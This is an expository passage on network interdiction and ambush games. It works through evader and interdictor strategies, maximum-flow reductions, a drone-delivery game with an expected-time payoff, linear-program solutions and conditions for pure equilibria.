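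A path can cross the blocking set more than once, although Boidot and colleagues assume in their proof that it crosses exactly once. For example, if arcs lead from O to a and b, from a to b, and from a and b to D, the smallest blocking set is {a, b}, and the path O, a, b, D passes through both nodes. The result still holds, because passing a second blocking node only gives the interdictor another chance to catch the evader.

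Bohacek, Hespanha and Obraczka (2002), in *Saddle Policies for Secure Routing in Communication Networks*, reduced a game with attacks on single nodes to a maximum flow in which each node has capacity 1/p. This was before Boidot and colleagues published what they believed was the first complete proof relating ambush games to maximum flows. Bohacek and colleagues also pointed out that, with equal success probabilities, minimising the largest risk means minimising the traffic through the busiest node, so the routes that hide the packets also balance the load on the network.

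### A seven-node example

Boidot and colleagues illustrate the ambush game with a network of seven nodes. The traveller starts at node 1, moves to node 2, 3 or 4, then to node 5 or 6, and finally to node 7. Nodes 2, 3 and 4 each connect to both 5 and 6, so there are six paths. An ambush always succeeds.

Nodes 5 and 6 together block every path and no single node does, so κ = 2 and the value is 1/2. The ambusher waits at 5 or 6 with probability 1/2 each. In the solution that Boidot and colleagues computed, the traveller takes each of the six paths with probability 1/6, passing nodes 2, 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each and nodes 5 and 6 with probability 1/2 each. The third node in the first group does not make the traveller safer, because every path still goes through 5 or 6. An evader who crosses twenty rivers with two bridges each is no worse off than one who crosses a single such river,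 and a third bridge over one of the twenty would not help.

The proof by Menger's theorem gives a different optimal lottery. The traveller could take the path through nodes 2 and 5 or the path through 3 and 6, each with probability 1/2, and never visit node 4. The chance of capture is again 1/2.

Boidot and colleagues observe that the computed solution spreads the traveller across the network, and suggest that optimal solutions are also the most deceptive. An earlier experiment shows that the spreading comes partly from the algorithm. In *Planning Random path distributions for ambush games in unstructured environments*, Boidot and Feron (2012) solved a game on a network with eight nodes and 13 arcs using two standard algorithms for linear programs. The interior-point algorithm gave a lottery over seven paths, while the simplex algorithm gave one over three. Both lotteries were optimal, but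 the first had a higher entropy (4.10 against 3.30), meaning that it spread its probability more evenly. Boidot and Feron suggested using entropy as a secondary objective to choose among optimal solutions.

The choice makes no difference against an ambusher who plays well, but it could matter against one who makes mistakes. In the seven-node network, an ambusher who mistakenly waits at node 2 catches the traveller one time in three if all six paths are in use, and one time in two if only two are. An ambusher at node 4 catches the traveller one time in three if all six are in use, and never if only two are. If the ambusher is equally likely to choose node 2, 3 or 4, the average is one in three in both cases. Spreading out over all six paths therefore reduces the traveller's worst-case risk from these mistakes, but not the average risk.

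### Attacks on arcs

In Washburn and Wood's original game, the capacities 1/p belong to arcs instead of nodes. According to Nehme's summary of their result in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction* (2009), the interdictor inspects arcs along a minimum cut, each with a probability inversely proportional to that arc's detection probability.

The value of the game can depend heavily on whether the interdictor attacks nodes or arcs. Suppose two roads lead from O to a town and two more lead from the town to D, and the interdictor always catches the evader when they meet. An interdictor who must choose one road catches the evader half the time, but one who can wait in the town always succeeds.

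Washburn and Wood proved that network flow algorithms find optimal strategies in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. A maximum-flow algorithm works on the arcs and nodes without listing any routes, which saves a lot of computation even on modest networks. Machado and Sinotti, for example, tested their method on a medium-sized network with about 58,000 routes.

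### Unknown origins and destinations

Washburn and Wood also solved problems in which there are several possible origins and destinations and the interdictor does not know which the evader will use. If the evader can pair any origin with any destination, a standard construction reduces the problem to the basic game. It adds an artificial origin with an arc to each real one and an artificial destination with an arc from each real one, and makes these arcs safe from attack. The solution then comes from the maximum flow between the two artificial nodes.

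This method fails when the evader cannot choose routes freely. Machado and Sinotti consider traffickers who must send fixed shares of their trips from each origin and to each destination, for example because the interdictor has estimates of how much each region produces and consumes. The largest flow may break these quotas. Suppose that routes A and B of the two-route network start from different towns, and that half of all trips must start from each town. The evader must then use each route for half the trips, so the interdictor attacks a every time, and the chance of capture rises from 0.308 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

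To solve such games, Machado and Sinotti start with an upper bound m on the flow that respects the quotas. They give each artificial arc a capacity equal to its quota times m and compute the maximum flow. If the flow equals m, it fills every artificial arc and so meets the quotas exactly. Otherwise they use the smaller flow as the bound and repeat. In the example, the town on route A can send at most 1.25 units, which must be half of the total, so the first bound is 2.5. Each artificial arc from the origin then has capacity 1.25. The maximum flow is 2.5, which equals the bound, so the method stops and the value is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

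*Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) studies a network designer who must choose a path for each of several origin-destination pairs, while an attacker picks one arc and gains a point for each path that uses it. Artificial end points would not work here, because flow could leave one pair's origin and arrive at another pair's destination. Calinescu and colleagues instead keep a separate flow for each pair and minimise the largest total flow on any arc, which can also be done in polynomial time.

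### The cost of ignoring length

An evader who cares only about avoiding capture may take very long routes. Boidot and Feron compared their randomised routes with two conventional planners, one that always takes the shortest path and one that always takes a path through low-risk nodes. They assumed that the ambusher eventually learns a fixed route but can learn only the probabilities used to choose a random one. After many trips, the ambusher caught the convoy with probability 0.33 on the randomised routes and with certainty on either fixed route. However, the randomised routes averaged 89.57 in length, against 31.24 for the shortest path and 40.87 for the low-risk path.

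Much of that extra distance added very little safety. When Boidot and Feron weighted risk by 0.99 and expected length by 0.01 in the objective, the average length fell to 33.14, but the convoy travelled more often through a dangerous area on the shorter route. Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron (2014) found in *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments* that a small weight on length also removes loops. Without it, a convoy could circle inside a single ambush area without adding to its risk, because the model counts only entries into an area.

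Bohacek and colleagues include path length in the payoff in another way. If the attacker intercepts a packet on its t-th hop from one node to the next, the loss is (1 + ε)^(t−1), so later interceptions cause larger losses. The rescaling still works, but the flow now grows by a factor of 1 + ε at every hop. When ε is zero, this is the ordinary game of capture, and when ε is very large, the packets use only paths with the fewest hops.

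Maximum flow is harder to apply when the players have other costs. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (2018) generalises the game so that the evader pays for transport and the interdictor pays for attacks. Because paths then differ in cost, the interdictor attacks some with higher probability than others, and a minimum cut no longer identifies the critical parts of the network.

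## How does the game change when the payoff is expected travel time?

A vendor who can send a second drone may care less about losing the first than about when the parcel arrives. Sanjab and colleagues therefore made expected delivery time the payoff of their 2017 game. The vendor, as evader, tries to minimize it, and the attacker, as interdictor, tries to maximize it. Earlier games had also used time or cost as the payoff. In Bell's *A game theory approach to measuring the performance reliability of transport networks* (2000), a traveller looks for the path with the lowest expected trip cost while an "evil entity" chooses how well the links perform. Planners often have no data on how frequently delays occur, so Bell replaced the missing statistics with an opponent who does the worst possible thing.

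### One lost drone and one replacement

If path h does not pass the interdictor's node n, the delivery takes f^h(D) minutes. If it does, there are two possible outcomes. With probability 1 − p_n the attack fails and the delivery still takes f^h(D). With probability p_n it succeeds, and the vendor sends a second drone along the same path, which is clear by then. The delivery then takes the f^h(n) minutes that the first drone wasted plus the f^h(D) minutes that the second one needs. The average is

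(1 − p_n) f^h(D) + p_n (f^h(n) + f^h(D)) = f^h(D) + p_n f^h(n)

Because l_hn is 0 when the path misses the node, one formula covers every cell of the payoff matrix:

m_hn = f^h(D) + l_hn p_n f^h(n)

The first term is the length of the path, which does not depend on what the interdictor does. The second is the average delay caused by the attack. The expected delivery time for a pair of lotteries is again y^T M x.

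### Why a late interception costs more

After a successful attack, a replacement drone starts again from O, so all progress is lost. Suppose a 12-minute path has one threat node, where attacks succeed half the time. Each meeting with the interdictor adds 1 minute on average if the node is 2 minutes from O, and 5 minutes if it is 10 minutes from O. The node's position would not matter to an evader who cared only about capture, but one who cares about travel time would rather fly a long safe stretch after the node than before it.

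If the interdictor knows the path, its best node is the one with the largest product p_n f^h(n), which may not be the one where an attack is most likely to succeed. An attack with a success probability of 0.9 at minute 2 causes an average delay of 1.8 minutes, while one with a success probability of 0.3 at minute 9 causes an average delay of 2.7 minutes.

The delay is also limited. Since the drone reaches every threat node before it reaches D, meeting the interdictor can at most double the expected time of a path. A short risky path can therefore beat a long safe one. Suppose one path takes 10 minutes and passes a threat node at minute 2, where attacks succeed with probability 0.9, and another takes 12 minutes and passes no threat node. Even if the interdictor is certain to be waiting, the risky path takes only 11.8 minutes on average. The evader should always choose it, even if that means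 losing the first drone nine times in ten. An evader who cared only about avoiding capture would always choose the safe path.

The penalty grows with the time already flown only because an interception sends the evader back to the start. In the contested routes of Černý and colleagues, a vehicle that runs into an attack carries on and pays a fixed penalty for that arc, and the penalty is the same at the beginning of the journey as at the end. The expected cost of a path is then a sum of separate arc costs, so an evader who knows the interdictor's odds can find the best path with an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. In the delivery game, the expected time on path h against an interdictor lottery x is

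Σ_k t_k (1 + s_k)

where the sum runs over the arcs k of the path, t_k is the travel time of arc k, and s_k is the sum of x_n p_n over all the threat nodes that the path visits after arc k. An arc therefore has no fixed cost of its own. Each minute spent on it costs more if the path goes on to dangerous places.

For the same reason, the passing probabilities w_n no longer determine the payoff, as they did in the capture game. Suppose the evader must cross two rivers, each with a left and a right bridge. It reaches the first river at minute 5 by the left bridge or minute 7 by the right one, and reaches either bridge over the second river 5 minutes later. An attack at any bridge succeeds with probability 0.5. One evader tosses a coin at each river, and another tosses a single coin and stays on the same side. Both pass every bridge with probability 0.5. The first evader reaches either bridge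 over the second river at minute 11 on average, so an attack there causes an expected delay of 0.5 × 0.5 × 11 = 2.75 minutes. When the second evader uses the right bridge over the second river, it always arrives at minute 12, so an attack there causes an expected delay of 0.5 × 0.5 × 12 = 3 minutes.

### The two-route network in minutes

For the two-route network, the matrix is:

| | Interdictor at a | Interdictor at b |
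|---|---|---|
| Evader on A | 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14 | 10 |
| Evader on B | 12 | 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 15 |

An evader who always takes A has an expected time of at most 14 minutes, and an interdictor who always waits at a ensures it is at least 12. To find the exact value, let the evader take A with probability q. The expected time is 14q + 12(1 − q) = 12 + 2q if the interdictor is at a, and 10q + 15(1 − q) = 15 − 5q if the interdictor is at b. The first rises with q and the second falls, so the evader minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, at q = 3/7.

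If the interdictor waits at a with probability r, route A takes 10 + 4r minutes on average and route B takes 15 − 3r. The two times are equal at r = 5/7. Both calculations give a value of 90/7, or about 12.86 minutes.

Without an interdictor the delivery would take 10 minutes, so the threat adds 2.86 minutes to the expected time. About 1.14 minutes come from the evader using the longer route more than half the time, and the other 1.71 from interceptions.

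The optimal odds differ from those of the capture game:

| What counts | Evader on A | Interdictor at a | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 5/13 ≈ 0.385 | 5/13 ≈ 0.385 | 0.308 |
| Expected time | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | 12.86 minutes |

The interdictor's odds change the most, from waiting mainly at b to waiting mainly at a. The interdictor now has to make the two routes equally slow instead of equally risky. Route A is two minutes faster before any delay, so the interdictor must add two more minutes of expected delay to it than to route B, and can do this only by being at a more often.

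The evader's odds change much less, because they only have to make the nodes equally good for the interdictor. The length of the evader's route counts toward the payoff whichever node the interdictor picks, so the lengths cancel and only the delays matter: 4 minutes at a and 3 at b. Setting 4q = 3(1 − q) gives q = 3/7. In the capture game, the corresponding numbers are 0.8 and 0.5. Meeting the interdictor at a is still worse for the evader, but by a smaller ratio, because the drone reaches b a minute later and has more time to lose there. The evader can therefore use A a little more often.

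Lengthening B changes the interdictor's probabilities but not the evader's, as long as B takes no more than 14 minutes. If B took 13 minutes, with b still at minute 6, the evader would still take A with probability 3/7, but the interdictor would wait at a with probability 6/7 instead of 5/7. If B takes more than 14 minutes, the evader always takes A and the interdictor always waits at a.

Using the odds from the capture game hurts the interdictor more than the evader. An evader who uses them risks an expected time of 13.08 minutes, only 13 seconds above the value of the travel-time game. If the interdictor uses them, an evader who notices can take route A and expect to travel for 11.54 minutes, about 1.3 minutes below the value.

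In the capture game, the evader would always take a third route with no threat nodes, however long it was. If that route took 13 minutes, an evader minimizing expected travel time would never use it, because randomizing between A and B already guarantees an expected time of 12.86 minutes. The interdictor would keep waiting at a and b, even though these nodes would no longer block every path. If the safe route took 12.5 minutes, the evader would always take it.

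### Two linear programs with the same optimal value

For larger networks, Sanjab and colleagues write the game as a pair of linear programs. The evader chooses y and v to

minimise v, subject to Σ_h y_h m_hn ≤ v for every node n, Σ_h y_h = 1 and y ≥ 0.

The interdictor chooses x and u to

maximise u, subject to Σ_n m_hn x_n ≥ u for every path h, Σ_n x_n = 1 and x ≥ 0.

A change of variables removes v and u. Every delivery takes some time, so all entries of M are positive, and so is v. Let ŷ_h = y_h / v. Dividing each of the evader's conditions by v leaves a 1 on the right-hand side, and the new variables add up to 1/v instead of 1. Making v small is the same as making 1/v large, so the evader's problem becomes

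maximise Σ_h ŷ_h, subject to Σ_h ŷ_h m_hn ≤ 1 for every node n and ŷ ≥ 0.

In the same way, x̂_n = x_n / u turns the interdictor's problem into

minimise Σ_n x̂_n, subject to Σ_n m_hn x̂_n ≥ 1 for every path h and x̂ ≥ 0.

Both programs have the optimal value 1/T, where T is the expected delivery time at equilibrium (Proposition 1 of the 2017 paper). This is because the new objectives are 1/v and 1/u, and v and u both equal the value of the game, T, at the optimum. Each player multiplies their solution by T to recover their lottery.

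In the two-route network, the evader's conditions are 14ŷ_A + 12ŷ_B ≤ 1 and 10ŷ_A + 15ŷ_B ≤ 1. Both hold with equality at ŷ_A = 1/30 and ŷ_B = 2/45, which add up to 7/90. The interdictor's solution is x̂_a = 1/18 and x̂_b = 1/45, which also add up to 7/90. So T = 90/7, and multiplying each solution by T gives back 3/7 and 4/7 for the evader and 5/7 and 2/7 for the interdictor.

In the capture game, each condition involved only the paths through one node, so it became a limit on the flow through that node. Here every path appears in every condition, because a delivery takes time even when the interdictor is waiting somewhere else. The conditions are no longer node capacities, so the evader cannot simply run a maximum-flow algorithm.

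The program has a variable for each path, but the evader does not need to use every path. A linear program of this form has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than conditions. There is one condition for each threat node (those for O and D are redundant, because an attack there never succeeds), so some optimal lottery uses no more paths than there are threat nodes.

### An example with eighteen paths

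Sanjab and colleagues solve the game numerically on their graph of ten nodes and 18 links. The drone flies from node 1 to node 2, 3 or 4, then to 5 or 6, then to 7, 8 or 9, and then to node 10. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths.

When both players judge risks correctly, the shortest path is not the one the vendor is most likely to choose. The same is true of the two-route network, where the evader takes the longer route with probability 4/7.

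The attacker divides the attacks among nodes 7, 8 and 9. These form a vertex cut that each path crosses exactly once, so the vendor cannot avoid the risk of attack by choosing a different path. But nodes 5 and 6 form a smaller vertex cut. If only capture counted and attacks were equally likely to succeed everywhere, the attacker would split the attacks between 5 and 6 and meet the drone half the time, instead of one time in three.

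A larger cut can be more attractive to the interdictor if attacks there come later in the journey. Suppose every path crosses a mountain pass at minute 2 and then one of two bridges at minute 18, and reaches D at minute 20. Attacks succeed with probability 0.5 at all three places. An interdictor at the pass always meets the drone, but adds only 0.5 × 2 = 1 minute to the journey. An interdictor who picks a bridge at random meets the drone only half the time, but adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 18 = 4.5 minutes. The interdictor should therefore always wait at a bridge, although waiting at the pass would catch twice as many drones. In the ten-node network, too, the interdictor concentrates on the last places where it can attack the drone before arrival.

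### What the clearing assumption leaves out

The 2017 model assumes that the path is cleared after the first interception, so a delivery can lose at most one drone. The expected delay therefore rises in proportion to p_n and stays finite even when attacks always succeed. If the interdictor stayed in place and each replacement faced the same danger, the factor p_n would become p_n/(1 − p_n), which is about 0.11 when p_n = 0.1 and 4 when p_n = 0.8. The model is thus a good approximation when attacks rarely succeed, but it makes very dangerous shortcuts look too attractive if nobody can remove the attacker.

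The value of the game also depends on the assumption that the replacement follows the same path. Suppose the interdictor shoots down a drone at b and the police then make the whole area safe. The vendor would do better to send the replacement along route A, which takes 10 minutes instead of 12. The entry for route B against b would fall from 15 to 14, and the value of the game would fall from 12.86 to 12.67 minutes. The difference is small here, but it grows with the gap between the shortest path and the path where the vendor lost the first drone.

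The 2017 game also leaves out the re-handling time t_a, which in *A Game of Drones* covers both noticing the attack and preparing a replacement. Adding it does not mean giving up the clearing assumption: the entry becomes f^h(D) + l_hn p_n (f^h(n) + t_a), and the linear programs keep the same form. In the two-route network, it has the following effect:

| Re-handling time | Evader on A | Interdictor at a | Expected delivery time |
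|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0.429 | 0.714 | 12.86 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0.407 | 0.556 | 14.44 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 0.388 | 0.412 | 31.41 minutes |

As the re-handling time t_a grows, both players' odds approach 0.385, the odds of the capture game. If a replacement takes an hour to prepare, whether the vendor loses a drone matters far more than whether the loss happens at minute 5 or minute 6, or whether the route takes 10 minutes or 12. The capture game is therefore the limiting case of the time game in which the delay from an interception is much longer than the flight. A vendor can also include the price of a lost drone and its parcel in t_a by converting that price into minutes.

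An average can also be the wrong measure when a delivery has a deadline. In the two-route network with no re-handling time, an undisturbed delivery takes 10 or 12 minutes and an intercepted one takes 15 or 18. If the deadline is 13 minutes, the delivery is late exactly when the interdictor succeeds, so the vendor should use the capture odds. If the deadline is 16 minutes, a delivery on route A is never late, so the vendor should always take that route.

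Finally, the game is played once. Sanjab and colleagues describe their earlier analysis as static in *A Game of Drones*. Shah and Nagaraja (2019) make a broader objection in *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles*, which studies attackers who jam the sensors of courier vehicles. They argue that a single round suits a conventional war, in which one side makes a single effort to destroy a network, but not a conflict in which attackers and couriers keep adapting to each other. In their model, a jammed courier also waits until someone tows it away and perhaps restarts it, rather than returning to the start of its route, so the delay need not grow with the distance it has travelled.

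Shah and Nagaraja also tested couriers that choose their routes at random on real city road networks, and found this mostly ineffective against attackers who target the busiest or most critical roads. This is limited evidence against the 2017 game, where the vendor uses odds calculated from travel times and success probabilities and faces a single attacker at a single node. Shah and Nagaraja's couriers wander from junction to junction or choose uniformly among paths that do not overlap, and their attackers have several units and many couriers to hit.

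## When does the game have an equilibrium, and when is randomising needed?

The capture game and the delivery-time game always have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, because their payoffs form a finite matrix and the minimax theorem applies. The same is true when the interdictor can attack several arcs at once, since it still has finitely many plans. Finding an equilibrium may still be hard, and Černý and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in their contested-routes game. An equilibrium may not exist when an intercepted evader has to start again or when the players misjudge risks, because the expected payoff is then no longer a plain average over the cells of one matrix.

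All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value and are interchangeable, so each player's set of optimal lotteries does not depend on which optimal lottery the opponent uses. Any weighted average of two optimal lotteries is also optimal. For example, in the graph with threat nodes P, Q, R and S, the evader could toss a coin to choose between the plan that reaches R through P and the one that reaches R through Q.

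Randomising is a burden, so it helps to know when one fixed path and one fixed node are enough.

### A test for fixed choices

A path h and a node n form a pure equilibrium if the entry m_hn is the smallest in its column and the largest in its row. The evader then has no better path against an attack at n, and the interdictor has no better node against path h. Neither player can gain by switching to a lottery, because its expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from single paths or nodes. The value of the game is then m_hn.

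In the capture game, m_hn is p_n if path h passes n and 0 if it does not. The entry at a pure equilibrium is the largest in its row and the smallest in its column. If that entry is 0, the whole row is 0, so path h passes no threat node, since attacks at threat nodes succeed with positive probability. If the entry is instead p_n, the column contains no 0, so every path passes n. No node on h is more dangerous than n, because p_n is the largest entry in the row.

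Both arguments also work in reverse, so fixed choices are enough if some path is free of threat, or if some node lies on every path and is the most dangerous node on at least one of them. In all other cases, at least one player has to randomise.

In the example of the mountain pass and the three bridges, every path goes through the pass, but attacks there succeed with probability only 1/4, while attacks at the bridges always succeed. The bridge is therefore the most dangerous node on each path, and the interdictor has to choose among the bridges at random. If attacks at one of the bridges succeeded with probability only 1/5, the pass would be the most dangerous node on the route over that bridge. The interdictor would then always wait at the pass, the evader would always cross that bridge, and the chance of capture would be 1/4.

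The routes in the two-route network share no threat node, so the capture game on it has no pure equilibrium, however small the risk on route A. If p_a were 0.01, the evader would still take route B about one time in fifty, which would lower the chance of capture only from 0.01 to 0.0098.

### Fixed choices when time counts

In the delivery-time game, path h and node n form a pure equilibrium if two inequalities hold:

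f^h(D) + l_hn p_n f^h(n) ≤ f^h′(D) + l_h′n p_n f^h′(n) for every path h′

l_hn p_n f^h(n) ≥ l_hn′ p_n′ f^h(n′) for every node n′

The upper inequality means that the evader has no path quicker on average than h when the interdictor attacks n. The lower one means that the interdictor has no node that causes a longer average delay than n when the evader takes h.

On a large graph, the evader's condition involves many paths, but it simplifies when h is the shortest path from O to D and passes through n. Another path through n could beat h only by reaching n sooner. Following that path to n and then h to D would be quicker than the shortest path, which is impossible, so only paths that avoid n matter. If n is the node on h with the largest average delay p_n f^h(n), then h and n form a pure equilibrium when every path that avoids n is at least p_n f^h(n) minutes longer than h, because no detour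 around n then saves the evader time on average.

In any other pure equilibrium, the evader takes a path with no threat nodes. If the evader's path passes through the interdictor's node, it must be a shortest path. Otherwise, a shorter path would exist. If that path avoided the node, the evader would do better by switching to it. If it passed through the node, it would be shorter either before or after the node, and the evader could replace that part of the original path with the shorter one.

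A game with a threat-free path may still have no pure equilibrium, because the interdictor may have to randomise to keep the evader on that path. Suppose the two-route network has a third route that takes 12.5 minutes and passes no threat node. In equilibrium, the evader always takes it. But the evader could switch to B and arrive in 12 minutes if the interdictor always waited at a, or switch to A and arrive in 10 if the interdictor always waited at b. The interdictor has to wait at a with a probability between 0.625 and 0.833 so that A and B each take at least 12.5 minutes on average. If the safe route took 12 minutes or less, always waiting at a would be enough.

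### The threshold at p_a = 0.4

Now let p_a vary in the original two-route network, with p_b still at 0.5:

| | Interdictor at a | Interdictor at b |
|---|---|---|
| Evader on A | 10 + 5p_a | 10 |
| Evader on B | 12 | 15 |

Route A is the shortest, and route B takes 2 minutes longer. The average delay at a is 5p_a minutes. When this is at most 2 minutes, that is, when p_a ≤ 0.4, the evader always takes A and the interdictor always waits at a. The value is then 10 + 5p_a minutes.

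Above 0.4, no cell passes the test. To make both nodes equally good for the interdictor, the evader takes A with a probability q that satisfies 5p_a q = 3(1 − q), so

q = 3/(5p_a + 3)

The interdictor waits at node a with probability 5/(5p_a + 3), which makes both routes equally slow on average, and the value of the game is 10 + 25p_a/(5p_a + 3) minutes.

| p_a | Evader on A | Interdictor at a | Value (minutes) | Best guarantee from a fixed route |
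|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 12.5 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 0.429 | 0.714 | 12.86 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 13.13 | 15 |

The value is continuous at the threshold, but the evader's optimal strategy jumps. At p_a = 0.4, both routes take 12 minutes against an interdictor at a, and any probability from 0.6 to 1 of taking route A is optimal. Just above the threshold, the only optimal probability is slightly below 0.6. If the evader always takes route A, the worst case at p_a = 0.45 is 12.25 minutes, only about six seconds more than the value. When attacks at a always succeed, the worst case for a fixed route is almost two minutes longer than for the best lottery.

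At p_a = 0.2, the evader who wants to arrive early always takes A, even though the interdictor is certain to be there and intercepts one delivery in five. An evader who cared only about avoiding capture would take B two times in seven and reduce the risk to one in seven.

Re-handling time shrinks the range in which fixed choices work. If replacing a drone takes t_a minutes, the delay at a becomes p_a(5 + t_a) and the threshold falls to 2/(5 + t_a), which is 0.2 for a re-handling time of five minutes and about 0.03 for an hour.

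### Infinitely many choices

An interdictor who can divide a force in any proportions has infinitely many plans, and an evader who can cross open ground along any curve has infinitely many paths. Such games may have no value, as in the game where both players name an integer and the larger number wins. Holzman (2024), in *The minimax property in infinite two person win lose games*, studies games where the payoff is always 0 or 1. Holzman proves that such a game and all its subgames, which are the games left after deleting some of the players' choices, have a value exactly when none of the subgames is a copy of the larger-number game.

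Other conditions are easier to check. Jean Ville proved in 1938 that a game has a value in mixed strategies if both sets of choices are compact and the payoff is continuous, meaning that a small change in either choice changes the payoff only slightly. *Duality Theorems and Vector Measures in Optimal Transportation Theory* (2025) proves that continuity in one player's choice is enough if the payoff is bounded and measurable.

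Interdiction often combines a finite choice of path with a continuous choice of effort. In *Ratio Game on a Network*, Washburn proves a theorem for games where the interdictor picks a point in a closed, bounded and convex set, and the evader picks one of finitely many paths together with a point in another such set. If the payoff for each path is continuous in both points, the game has a value and both players have optimal strategies, which may be mixed.

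If the payoff is also concave in the interdictor's point and convex in the evader's, the interdictor does not need to randomise, and the evader needs to randomise only over paths. Once the evader has drawn a path, using the average of the possible points is at least as good for the evader as drawing one of them at random, because the payoff is convex in the evader's point.

Washburn applies this to roadside bombs. The interdictor divides a mine-laying effort among the roads, giving road j a share x_j. The evader picks a path and divides a clearing effort, giving road j a share y_j. If both sides work at the same overall rate, the average number of mines on a path is the sum of x_j/(q_j y_j) over its roads, where q_j is the chance that a clearing team finds and removes a given mine on a visit to road j. This payoff has no upper limit as y_j approaches 0, so it breaks the theorem's continuity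 condition. Requiring at least a small amount of clearing on every road would restore continuity, but Washburn omits this requirement because the evader has no reason to make the payoff large.

In an example with five roads and four possible paths, the evader uses three of them, with probabilities 0.47, 0.20 and 0.33, and meets 12.6 mines on average. If the interdictor knew the path before laying the mines, the average would be 21. The interdictor gains nothing from secrecy or randomising, because spreading mines over several roads has the same effect as choosing one road at random.

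### Ambushes in open country

In the continuous game of Boidot and colleagues, a traveller crosses a polygonal area with obstacles, and an ambusher picks a point and catches the traveller if the path comes within a distance R of it. The payoff is discontinuous in both players' choices, since a slight move of the path or the ambush can switch it between 0 and 1. The game still has a value. If a sequence of ambush points that all catch a given path converges, an ambush at the limit point also catches it, which is the one-sided continuity that Sion's theorem needs in the maximiser's choice.

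Boidot and colleagues go further and construct optimal strategies. A barrier is a line from one side of the area to the other that every route must cross. It may run through obstacles, so the ambusher need only cover the gaps between them. An ambush covers a stretch of length 2R, so a gap of length s takes s/2R ambush points, rounded up to a whole number. Let l_R be the smallest number of points that covers a whole barrier. An ambusher who picks one of these points at random catches any traveller with probability at least 1/l_R. The traveller can find l_R paths that are everywhere more than 2R apart, so no ambush reaches two of them. Picking one of these paths at random keeps the chance of capture to at most 1/l_R, so the value of the game is 1/l_R.

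The ambusher should use the barrier that takes the fewest ambush points, which may not be the shortest. Suppose that R is 100 metres. A barrier with two gaps of 220 metres needs four points, while one with a single gap of 580 metres needs three, although it has more open ground to cover. The ambusher should therefore use the longer barrier, and will succeed one time in three. Fixed choices are enough only if l_R = 1, when a single ambush point closes off the whole area and the traveller cannot avoid capture.

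Boidot and colleagues also solve the game on a network of sample points, because the polygon may be unknown or the harm may differ from place to place. They tested this on an area where the game's value is 1/5. On a grid of 25 points the value was 1, because the grid had no two paths far enough apart. As they made the grid finer, the value fell to 1/3 and then to 1/5. It can't fall below 1/5, because the network never contains more well-separated paths than the area itself, but it can rise again, because a finer grid need not include the points of the coarser one. They prove convergence for two standard kinds of randomly sampled network, PRM* and RRG. For grids they have only numerical evidence, from 25 randomly generated areas.

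### When the gains and losses do not cancel

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, whether or not it is zero-sum. As in zero-sum games, though, a game may not have an equilibrium in fixed choices. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), a defender places sensors while an attacker uses one or both of two routes. Each sensor placement that makes one route unprofitable leaves the other open, so the attacker moves there, and the defender then wants to move the sensors. Outside the zero-sum case, an equilibrium strategy is also no longer guaranteed to protect a player whose opponent departs from equilibrium.

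*Strategic Network Interdiction* (Hong, 2011) studies an evader who has a quantity q of harmful goods and can split them among several paths. The interdictor can close any set of arcs. For each unit that arrives, the evader gains ℓ and the interdictor loses ℓ. When the interdictor closes arcs, it loses an amount equal to their total capacity, and the evader gains the same amount because the network is disrupted. The evader also pays e for every unit sent, with e less than ℓ, and the interdictor doesn't receive this money.

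Let C be the capacity of the minimum cut. If q is at most C/ℓ, the game has a pure equilibrium in which the evader sends everything and the interdictor closes nothing. Hong gives an example with C = 3, ℓ = 2 and q = 1, in which the evader sends 2/3 of a unit along one path and 1/3 along another. The second path begins with an arc of capacity 1, so closing that arc would cost the interdictor 1 and save only 2/3. If the evader sent the whole unit along the second path, closing the arc would save 2, so the interdictor would close it.

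For larger quantities, there is no equilibrium in fixed choices. If the interdictor always closes the minimum cut, the evader sends nothing. The interdictor then has no reason to close anything, and the evader starts sending again. With C = 3, ℓ = 4, e = 1 and q = 5, Hong finds an equilibrium in which the interdictor closes the minimum cut with probability 3/4, and the evader sends the maximum flow of 3 units with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. If the evader has only 1.5 units, the interdictor still closes the cut with probability 3/4, and the evader sends all 1.5 units with probability 1/2.

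Hong's game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, so they are interchangeable, although Hong describes the game as neither zero-sum nor strictly competitive. The two payoffs add up to a constant minus e times the amount sent, and this amount depends only on the evader's choice. Adding e times the amount sent to the interdictor's payoff therefore makes the sum constant and does not change how the interdictor ranks plans. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* uses the same method, together with a change of units, for its game with transport and attack costs.

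The interdictor's equilibrium strategy in Hong's game is not a security strategy, meaning one that minimises its worst-case loss. In the example with ℓ = 4, the interdictor loses 3 on average at the equilibrium. If the evader switched to sending the maximum flow every time, it would earn as much as before, but the interdictor's average loss would rise to 1/4 × 12 + 3/4 × 3 = 5.25. An interdictor who always closes the minimum cut loses 3 whatever the evader does, but this is not an equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is a security strategy, because the evader cannot increase the interdictor's loss without gaining from it. *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions* (2015) also reports that, in a related game, the only strategy with the best worst-case payoff is not an equilibrium strategy.

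### Several interdictors

Sreekumaran, Hota and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Agent Decentralized Network Interdiction Games*, consider several interdictors on one network, such as the security agencies of different countries. Each has a budget for lengthening arcs and wants to make its own evader's shortest path as long as possible. The evaders see the lengthened arcs before they choose their paths. No interdictor wants to obstruct another, but each cares only about its own evader.

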